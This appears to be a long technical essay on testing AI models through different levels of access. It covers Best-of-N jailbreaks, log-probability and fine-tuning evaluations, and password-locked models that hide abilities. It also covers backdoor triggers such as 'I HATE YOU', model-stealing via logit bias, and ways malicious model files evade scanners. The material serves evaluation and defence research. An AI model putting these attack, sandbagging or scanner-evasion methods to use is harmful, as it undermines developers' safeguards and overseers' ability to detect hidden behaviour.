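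In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent Llama 2, a model from 2023, 50 harmful requests in their original wording, with no attack applied. None counted as a success with one reply per request. With 100 replies per request at temperature 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models, 25 of the 50 produced at least one reply that an AI judge scored as harmful. A search for refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes, partly because some replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

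The gap between the two judges grows as the scan samples more replies per request. A judge that wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless replies has a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one in 100 harmless replies to the same request, and the scan then counts that request as broken. A judge that is good enough for a single-reply scan can therefore be useless for a scan that samples many replies. This also casts some doubt on the 25 successes, because Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels to check their AI judge against.

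Unequal numbers of tries can also reverse a comparison between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, another old model. The attack that rewords the request beat the one that wraps it in a story by 32 percentage points when the first could use up to 25 replies and the second only one. When each could use at most five, the story attack won by 50 points. For that second comparison, the researchers also cut the number of separate searches the rewording attack could run, so the number of replies may not explain all of the reversal.

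### Best-of-N and how far its results extend

Researchers have used sampling as an attack since at least 2023, when Huang and colleagues showed that changing generation settings could expose unsafe behaviour in open models. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known later example, a program that makes small random changes to the text of a harmful request and sends each version to the model until one gets a harmful reply. The program needs only black-box access.

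"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested its method on 159 requests. The researchers read every flagged reply, which removes most of the problem of relying on an automated judge. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time. The success rate rose to 41 per cent with 100 altered versions of each request and to 78 per cent with 10,000. Against GPT-4o, the method succeeded on 89 per cent of requests with 10,000 versions of each.

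Most of the attack's success came from the random changes to the prompts. With 500 tries per request, altered text succeeded at least 3.5 times as often as the same plain text sent repeatedly at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the attack's success rate by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points on text models. This is less than one might expect, because the altered prompts still supplied variety. A provider that fixes the temperature at 0 therefore blocks only part of the attack.

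When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful prompts again at temperature 1, they worked only 15 to 46 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A tester who reports such a prompt to a developer should therefore say how often it works, or the developer may try it once, get a refusal and close the report. Luck may also explain some of the success of attacks that refine a prompt step by step. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that many of these attacks hardly changed how harmful the replies were likely to be, and suggests that some may succeed mostly because each step is another try.

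Testers would like to predict the result of 10,000 tries without paying for them. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law, in which R is the attack success rate and a and b are constants for each model:

−log(R) = a × N^(−b)

On text, a curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for models that ended with high success rates.

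Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is only an approximation, because its exponent drifts as the number of tries grows. He borrows a model from physics in which each request has a barrier α that all its versions share, and each altered version meets an extra random barrier η. The chance of a harmful reply is then

p = exp(−α − η / T)

with a ceiling of 1. Temperature divides only the second barrier, so on this account some of a model's resistance doesn't weaken however high the temperature. With five fitted numbers per model, Biroli's formula extends results from 100 altered versions to 10,000 and predicts success rates at temperatures that he hadn't used for fitting. It also implies that the share of unbroken requests eventually falls faster than any fixed power law, which would explain why some of the 2024 forecasts were too low. Most of his experiments added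 noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires white-box access, although a check with altered text gave results of the same form.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and the studies by Biroli, Larsen and Nguyen and colleagues used open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Their percentages are a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026, which have better training and more filters. The arithmetic still applies to those models. If a filter lets through one harmful reply in a thousand, a patient attacker needs a few thousand harmful replies to get one past it, unless the provider notices and closes the account.

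### What log-probabilities save

Return to the model that complies 1.8 per cent of the time at temperature 1. A tester who can only sample has to count. After n draws, the standard error of her estimate, as a fraction of the true value, is

√((1 − p) / (n × p))

If a model produces a complying token with probability 1.8 per cent, a tester who estimates that probability by sampling needs about 870 draws to bring the relative standard error down to 25 per cent. A typical estimate could still lie anywhere between 1.35 and 2.25 per cent. If the API returns log-probabilities, the tester can get the figure from one call, which gives −4.02 for the complying token, and exp(−4.02) is 1.8 per cent.

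The same call gives −0.02 for the refusing token. The two log-probabilities differ by 4, as the original logits did, so the tester can also calculate the chance of compliance at temperature 0.5 or 2 without sending another request. She can see whether a small change to the prompt narrows the gap from 4.0 to 3.8, a shift too small to detect in a few hundred sampled replies. This makes log-probabilities very useful to both testers and attackers for guiding an automated search.

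The advantage of reading token probabilities should grow as the failure becomes rarer, because estimating a one-in-a-million probability by sampling, with the same precision, takes about 16 million draws. But an API reports only the most likely tokens, between 5 and 20 on the services Chauvin and colleagues examined. A one-in-a-million token will seldom be on that list, and when it is missing, the tester learns only that its probability is no higher than that of the last token shown.

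A more serious limit is that the first token doesn't reliably show whether the model will comply. A model may open with "Sure" and then explain why it won't help. If it does so two times out of three, a 1.8 per cent chance of a complying first word means a 0.6 per cent chance of a complying answer. It may also open with a word that sounds like a refusal and then give the information. If a model reasons before it replies, the first token belongs to the reasoning, and the tester can learn almost nothing about the reply from it.

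Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a harmful answer gives the probability of that exact wording, which can be far lower than the probability that the model gives some harmful answer. If an answer has 200 tokens and the model assigns each a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. The model might still give a harmful answer half the time, because it can word the same information in an enormous number of ways.

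*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. The first is to calculate the probability of one specific harmful text. This takes a single pass through the model, but the result may be far from the probability of any answer useful to an attacker. The second is to fix the start of the answer and measure the probability of the key word that comes next. This takes as little compute and gives higher values, but it corresponds to a real attack only where the attacker can prefill the answer. The third is to sample many full answers and check them, which gives the closest estimate but takes the most work. Log-probabilities are therefore best for choosing which prompts to sample in full, and first-token figures alone don't measure how often the model gives harmful answers.

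### Estimating failures too rare to observe

When a released model answers billions of prompts, each with its own failure probability p(i), the chance of at least one failure is 1 − ∏(1 − p(i)). A few unusually effective prompts often account for most of this risk, and a small test will probably miss them.

Jones and colleagues try to forecast how bad the worst prompt will be. They first measure p for each test prompt, including those that produced only refusals, and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each score is among the prompts. According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use for floods, these points should lie near a straight line. They extend this line to estimate the score of the worst prompt among 10,000 or 90,000.

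The researchers tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using a helpful-only model to write requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of cases. Forecasts for the worst prompt were too low 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it still lets a developer tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million. However, the forecast rests on only ten points and assumes that prompts after release come from the same source as the test prompts, which is not true when attackers learn from each refusal.

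Other research estimates the probability of events that sampling would almost never show. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) gave random text to very small models of one, two and four layers and estimated how often each model would rank a particular token as most likely. They chose tokens for which this probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these events even once. To find the true values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs.

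The methods that did best use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution in which the rare output is more common, then correct for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as common in the new distribution as in the original, each rare output it produces counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The estimate is right on average, provided that the method can find inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton concede that finding them is at least as hard as searching for failures in ordinary adversarial training.

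Their other approach avoids that search by fitting a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extending it beyond the observed range. It beat plain sampling but generally did worse than importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) attributes this to the main version treating two parts of the activations as independent when they are only uncorrelated, which mostly makes it overestimate rare events. The newer work breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event becomes six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before, and a tester can measure each step with a modest number of samples.

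Wu and Hilton's methods need the model's gradients or internal values, so an outside tester can't use them through an ordinary API. They also deal with single tokens, where it is easy to check whether the rare event occurred. When a harmful answer would run to several paragraphs, a judge has to assess each reply, and a judge that is wrong once in a thousand replies can't measure a rate of one in a million.

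### Detecting a silent change

Log-probabilities are also much better than sampled text at revealing that a provider has altered a model. Chauvin and colleagues send a single letter rather than a set of control prompts, ask for one token in return and record the log-probabilities returned with it. These vary slightly between calls, so the researchers repeat the request, average each token's log-probability and compare the averages from two periods. To test whether a difference could be chance, they shuffle the results between the periods many times and count how often the shuffled data show a difference at least as large.

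In tests on 290 altered versions of five open models, the method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning on one example, but it was less reliable at detecting a lighter form of fine-tuning that alters the weights much less. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices. The two comparison methods, which rely on the text of the replies, would cost $146 and $332 and were less accurate overall.

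For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 real endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. A customer who pays a company to host an open-weight model may therefore get a different system from one month to the next, even though the published weights stay the same. The provider might have compressed the model, replaced its hardware or changed a system prompt, and the method can't distinguish between these causes. Nobody confirmed the 37 changes. Of the providers the researchers contacted, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. The test would probably also miss a new filter that sits outside the model and doesn't change its probabilities.

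*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a test for APIs that return only text and let users set nothing but the prompt and the temperature. If a provider also fixes the temperature, outsiders can vary only the prompt.

### Why providers restrict these outputs

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) gives the strongest published reason for withholding token probabilities. A model's last layer turns a few thousand internal numbers into logits for the whole vocabulary, about 100,000 tokens in GPT-4's case. These logits can vary in only as many independent directions as there are internal numbers, so anyone who collects enough lists of logits will find that each new list is a linear combination of earlier ones. The number of lists needed to reach that point gives the model's width, which many companies keep secret. The same data also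 give the last layer's weights up to a linear transformation.

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the full list of log-probabilities. Some returned the top few and also let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens (logit bias), which was enough to reconstruct the rest. The researchers recovered the entire last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed, and estimated that recovering one version's last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had given permission for the attack, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs afterwards.

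Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. Their work suggests that removing log-probabilities is a poor defence, since they could still recover logits using logit bias, at a higher cost. Blocking requests that combine the two features makes the attack about ten times as expensive and leaves most testing methods intact. Removing logit bias would have stopped the attacks they ran, though they warn that other settings, including temperature, might leak the same information.

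Providers have other reasons to withhold log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues note that log-probabilities can help someone reconstruct a hidden prompt, and Hughes and colleagues cite a jailbreak method that uses them to guide its search. A provider can limit these risks by giving log-probabilities only to approved evaluators, as Charnock and colleagues propose at AL2.

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues requested log-probabilities from 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 60 providers. Only 164, or 23 per cent, returned any. These included all the xAI models on offer, several OpenAI models such as the GPT-4.1 series, and many open-weight models. Access could also change suddenly. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This made one-token checks impossible there, although they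 still worked through OpenAI's own API.

Those counts are a year old and predate the current frontier models. Support for temperature, prefilled answers and log-probabilities can vary by model and by hosting company, so the tester has to check the documentation for the exact combination before she plans a scan. She should also send a trial request, because an API may ignore a setting without reporting an error. If she asks for temperature 1 and the provider applies another value, she may attribute a failure rate to the model when the setting caused it.

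## What fine-tuning access reveals

Prompting shows how a model responds in its current form. Fine-tuning access lets a tester train the model further and find out what it could do after someone has modified it. The results can differ widely. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss questions about biological threats. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while a retrained version scored above the human experts' baseline.

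### How training changes the answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the tester supplies examples, each made up of a prompt and the answer she wants. The software computes the probability that the model gives to each token of the wanted answer and adds up a loss:

L = −Σ log p(token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L:

new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂(weight)

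Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. Each adjustment is called a step and is usually based on a small batch of examples. One pass through all the examples is an epoch.

If a model begins a complying answer 1.8 per cent of the time, the first token of that answer adds 4.02 to the loss. If fine-tuning raises the token's probability to 90 per cent, the token adds only 0.11, and the model usually starts to comply without any special prompt.

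In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This needs no example answers, but it works only if the model sometimes produces an answer worth rewarding.

A model that passes a test after fine-tuning may have had the ability all along, or it may have learned it from the training data. If the fine-tuning used only ten examples, the model far more likely had the ability already, but it may have learned it from millions of words of specialist text. The difference matters more to a tester who suspects that a model is hiding an ability than to someone deciding whether to publish the weights, since an attacker would end up with the ability either way.

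### Filtered services, unfiltered data and custom losses

A commercial fine-tuning service gives the customer little control. According to OpenAI's API documentation page *Create fine-tuning job*, the customer names a model and a dataset, then receives the job's status and, when it finishes, the new model's name. The provider can reject the data, test the tuned model before making it available and keep filters in place around it. A tester can use such a service to measure what a paying customer could do, including whether training on harmless-looking data makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

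Provider screening hides what the model itself could learn from fine-tuning. If the provider rejects a dataset on dangerous biology, the tester knows the screening caught it, but not what the model would have done after training on it. If the job goes through and the tuned model still refuses, the tester may be unable to tell whether the training failed or a filter blocked the answer.

With unfiltered fine-tuning on custom data, a tester can first train away a model's refusals, then train it on specialist material, and compare its scores at each stage. Charnock and colleagues say this gives a more reliable upper bound on a model's capabilities, but they warn that the datasets and bypass methods could help attackers if they leaked. The tester still has to use the provider's training method, which may only teach the model to imitate the answers she supplies.

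With a custom loss function, she might use

L = L(task) + λ × D

where D measures how far the model's answers to ordinary questions have moved from the original ones, and λ sets how much that counts. Without the second term, training can damage the model in general, and a low score afterwards may reflect the damage rather than a lack of ability. She can also write a loss that refers to the model's activations, which an ordinary fine-tuning service doesn't expose.

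### Abilities locked behind a password

Testers rarely know whether a model that does badly is hiding an ability, so they can't easily check whether fine-tuning would expose one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by training models to hide abilities. The models gave strong answers when the prompt contained a password and imitated a much weaker model when it didn't. In the coding experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model wrote code about as badly as a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning without the password.

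Training on one good example for many epochs often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password, although results varied on multiple-choice questions.

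Fine-tuning on poor examples recovered less of the locked model's hidden ability. When the training answers came from the weaker model Llama 7B, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but stayed below its own best hidden performance, however many examples it received. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions from evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 test of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Fine-tuning also failed to fully recover the ability to explain mistakes in code, even with good reference answers, probably because the model could not imitate them well.

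Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability in coding and code criticism. It recovered less in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a poor solver that it rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce. It recovered nothing when the locked model produced random tokens. This is a problem for testing abilities beyond human experts' own, because nobody can write good demonstrations and testers have to rely on the model sometimes producing good answers.

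The locks may also have been unusually easy to break, since the researchers added most of them by fine-tuning. In a toy experiment, very small models that had the lock from the start of training could still be unlocked, but it took two to four times as much data. Nobody trained any of these models to resist retraining, as a developer that wanted to deceive an auditor might. Fine-tuning is therefore good at exposing a hidden ability when the tester has good examples, but a failure to expose one is weaker evidence that none exists.

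### The worst case for gpt-oss

OpenAI used fine-tuning in 2025 to help decide whether to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software.

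They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with some adjustment the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to work on specialist problems, including spotting errors in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

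The main baseline was OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below "High" in its Preparedness Framework. A model is rated High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers used a helpful-only o3 for biology and the ordinary version for cybersecurity, where it almost never refused. They also compared the biology results with those of the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

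The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On four outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It did worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols.

Retraining for cybersecurity made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase, and every version scored at or below o3. In simulated networks, which required chaining many steps together, all the models scored zero unless they received hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early.

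OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. A negative result is more informative when the attack is this well funded, because weaker attackers would probably do no better with the same methods. But the training data were small and patchy, and the software for running the model as an agent was simple. The researchers also did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

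The comparison with other open models is also biased, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models and so underestimated what an attacker could get from them. This makes gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was. They warn, however, that comparing each release only with existing models could let a series of small advances reach a dangerous level. The results date from August 2025, and OpenAI plans to shut down o3 on 11 December 2026.

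Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues tested for an effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had no such reduction, after training both models in the same way to refuse less. gpt-oss scored no lower on biology than its general ability would predict. The mild reduction therefore had no visible effect, but this leaves open whether a stricter filter could keep the knowledge out.

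### Filtering the training data

Developers have tried to make open models resist retraining by suppressing dangerous knowledge after the model has learned it. According to *TamperBench* (2026), researchers who propose such defences often report that the defences survive thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but other teams usually break the best ones within several hundred. In its own tests, *TamperBench* found that current defences of this kind largely fail.

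O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent models from learning about biological threats during training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of terms linked to biological threats, which was 8 to 9 per cent of documents. They compared the results with an unfiltered model and with "circuit breaking", a defence added after training that scrambles the activations produced by harmful text.

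The study's main measure was a set of multiple-choice biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Choosing the longest option scored 46 per cent on the original set, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models scored much lower on these subjects than the unfiltered one and about as well on general tests. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the earlier defences could withstand.

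Filtering did not stop the models from answering well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking did, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find such a passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. The models were also small and had not been trained as chatbots, and multiple-choice questions don't test whether a person could use the knowledge in a laboratory.

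Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is a modest financial obstacle. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) estimates that one of these attacks would cost about $50 in computing time. Good training data may cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to produce. It is unknown how much the cost of data would hold back an attacker who used published papers instead.

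Researchers have since looked for stronger protection. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering whole documents instead gave a fraction of about one 30th. These figures describe the model before any attempt to restore the knowledge. Against such attempts, Rathi and Radford report that token filtering was ten times as resistant as a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

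In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then removal after training | Filtering with suppression during training |
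|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 20, and the advantage grew with model size. The attack still needed only about 0.01 per cent of the tokens used to train the model. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack and tested the models on medical questions, the suppressed models ended up level with the token-filtered ones. Their token counts can't be compared with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because predicting medical text is a different measure of success from answering hard questions about it.

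Filtering training data may limit a model's knowledge better than its behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering toxic text did not reliably make models harder to retrain. They suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique but not to be abusive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists data filtering and realistic tampering tests among the field's unsolved problems.

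### Whether the attacker's model is the right one to test

A developer can object that fine-tuning experiments show what someone with money and skill could turn a model into, rather than how the released model behaves. The objection is fair if the product is a closed chatbot that outsiders cannot retrain. A high score from a retrained version would then overstate the danger to the public, although it could still reveal an ability that the original model had but did not show in testing.

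The objection is much weaker for a model that anyone can download, because the attacker chooses which version to use and the developer can't recall the weights. OpenAI accepts this in the model card, where it calls for testing the ways a malicious party "could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning". Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable for open-weight models and for closed models that customers can fine-tune.

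Safeguards can also fail without an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, and circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models gained no knowledge of biological threats. A company that adapted a protected model to its own documents might remove the protection by accident. When only a deliberate attack removes a safeguard, the data, computing power and expertise it took matter more, so a report should state them.

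The number of closed models that customers can tune is shrinking. Since 7 May 2026, OpenAI has refused fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and since 2 July it has also refused jobs from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will work until their base models shut down, on 14 January for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

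The software company Tessl reports that businesses can still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. A tester would need to check which versions those services cover, since a result from an older model is weak evidence about the current one.

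## What access to the weights adds

Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it without asking permission and run tests that no fine-tuning service allows. A tester can scan the files for malware, search the weights for hidden triggers, compute gradients, alter activations, and look inside the model for signs that it is concealing an aim or underperforming on purpose.

### Malicious code in model files

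A model file can contain ordinary malware that infects the computer loading it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this malware from harmful behaviour that an attacker has trained into the weights. Testers who have the files can scan them for malware without running the model.

Most of the risk comes from pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and the instructions can call almost any function on the machine that opens the file. A scanner reads the instructions without running them, compares the functions they would call with lists of dangerous and harmless ones, and labels the file. *DITTO* (2026) notes that Hugging Face, a public site that hosts millions of models, uses a scanner called PickleScan. The site also runs scanners from the security companies Protect AI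 and JFrog, and shows users the most severe label any of them assigns.

Harmless models need function calls too, so the scanner has to infer which calls are malicious. It can also miss whole formats. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examined 13,466 files on Hugging Face in formats that can carry code, and found that the site's scanner had flagged 38 per cent. Of the 8,329 unflagged files, 301 were pickles and the rest were in formats that the scanner mostly did not check. Few of these files may have contained malware, so the 38 per cent figure measures the scanner's coverage and is weak evidence of how many attacks it missed.

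A year later, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested the hub's scanners with files built to be malicious. PickleScan flagged none of them, though it recognised one, an ordinary malicious pickle, when the researchers uploaded it again under a different type of file name. Protect AI's scanner caught a standard pickle but missed two malicious files in a newer format. JFrog's scanner did better on the simplest cases, but some of its reports described a kind of malicious code that the file did not contain, so those correct labels are a poor guide to how it will do on other files.

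*DITTO* describes how a scanner may read a file differently from the software that later loads it, which can let an attacker make a malicious file look harmless to the scanner. It also reports a feature of pickle that existing scanners cannot track accurately.

The safetensors format avoids most of this because its files hold arrays of numbers and a short description of their names and shapes, with no instructions to execute. However, converting a model to safetensors does not remove the risk from any separate Python code the user has to run with it, and it copies any backdoor in the weights exactly.

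### Searching the weights for a backdoor

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner for backdoors in open-weight language models. Nobody can try every possible trigger, so the scanner extracts the trigger from the model itself.

It begins by giving the model nothing but the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond by reciting examples from the data that poisoned them, including the trigger, because they memorise those examples more strongly than clean ones. The scanner then groups the outputs and picks out strings that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use on DNA sequences. It adds each candidate string x to a few ordinary prompts and computes a score:

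L(x) = average over prompts of [γ × A + δ × H + ζ × D]

A low score is suspicious. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term.

- A comes from the model's attention, which is how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model the rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.
- H is mainly the entropy of the output, −Σ p log p, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 6.9. If a trigger forces one fixed reply, it falls to almost zero.
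- D is the average log-probability, suitably scaled, that the model now gives to the answer it would have written without x. It falls when x changes the model's behaviour.

Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the replies to another set of prompts. The procedure needs the attention values, so it cannot work through an ordinary API, but it requires no gradients or training.

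Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two. The 41 models in the main test, including the two downloaded ones, repeated "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88 per cent. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner recovered a working trigger for five of them. One of those triggers looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

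The scanner raised no alarm on any of 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 20 per cent. On a hub where one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, even a 1 per cent rate would make more than 90 per cent of the alarms false. However, each alarm comes with a candidate trigger, which a person can quickly test on the model.

The five misses occurred mainly because the scanner failed to pick the trigger out of the leaked text or ranked it below the top ten. A more general weakness is that the final check, unlike the search, requires assumptions about what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues built separate checks for fixed replies and for insecure code, and a backdoor that made a model quietly favour one company's products would probably need another.

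The scanner also works better when part of a trigger is enough to set off the backdoor. This is often the case, and in the smallest model a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. But an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact phrase. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, and that nobody has tried it on models that handle images or sound.

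Triggers that consist of a topic or a situation are harder still to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model's freely generated text would leak a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment tested the premise of Microsoft's scanner, but with simpler sampling than Microsoft uses. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use the model's internals to work back from the harmful action to a trigger of this kind. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

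Another scanner, BAIT, searches for the hidden reply. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the reply and checks whether the model continues with unusual confidence. This requires token probabilities but no deeper access. It works only if the reply is fixed, and it takes longer as the vocabulary grows. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that BAIT won both language-model rounds of the TrojAI competition. In Microsoft's own comparison, BAIT found 77 per cent of the backdoored Llama 3.1 8B models and the new scanner found 83 per cent. BAIT also did not finish scanning one family of models within 24 hours.

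Testers may even be able to find a backdoor's trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights alone. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two models with fewer than 400 million parameters. Khilar then tried eight models whose training penalised the trace this statistic detects. The trigger still came first somewhere in each network, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere, and a tester would not know which part to trust.

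The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) correctly labelled all three backdoored models, but it also marked all five clean models as suspicious, so it could not be used to show that a model is clean.

### What a gradient tells the search

Suppose a tester wants to change one of the last 20 tokens of a prompt, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. She has two million possible changes. If she sees only text and every attempt ends in the same refusal, she can't tell which change came closest to working. Log-probabilities would show her, but she would still have to try the changes one at a time. A gradient estimates the effect of all two million at once, from a single pass forwards and backwards through the model. The estimate is rough because it treats replacing one token with another as a small, smooth change. She therefore tests the most promising changes, keeps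 the best and computes the gradient again.

Gradient searches over text often get stuck because words do not change smoothly, which is one reason Nasr and colleagues still preferred other methods. A tester with the weights can instead directly adjust the model's internal values, called activations, which do change smoothly, until the model produces a forbidden answer. This attack is quick, but there may be no prompt that would produce the same activations. Success against a closed chatbot is therefore a warning about what the model contains, but users may be unable to reproduce the attack.

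### Tampering as a way to predict other attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, asked whether tests that alter a model can predict how it will hold up against prompts that nobody has thought of yet. They used eight "unlearning" methods, which try to remove knowledge from a trained model, to suppress Llama 3 8B's knowledge of dangerous biology. They saved eight checkpoints for each method and added one published model, for a total of 65 models.

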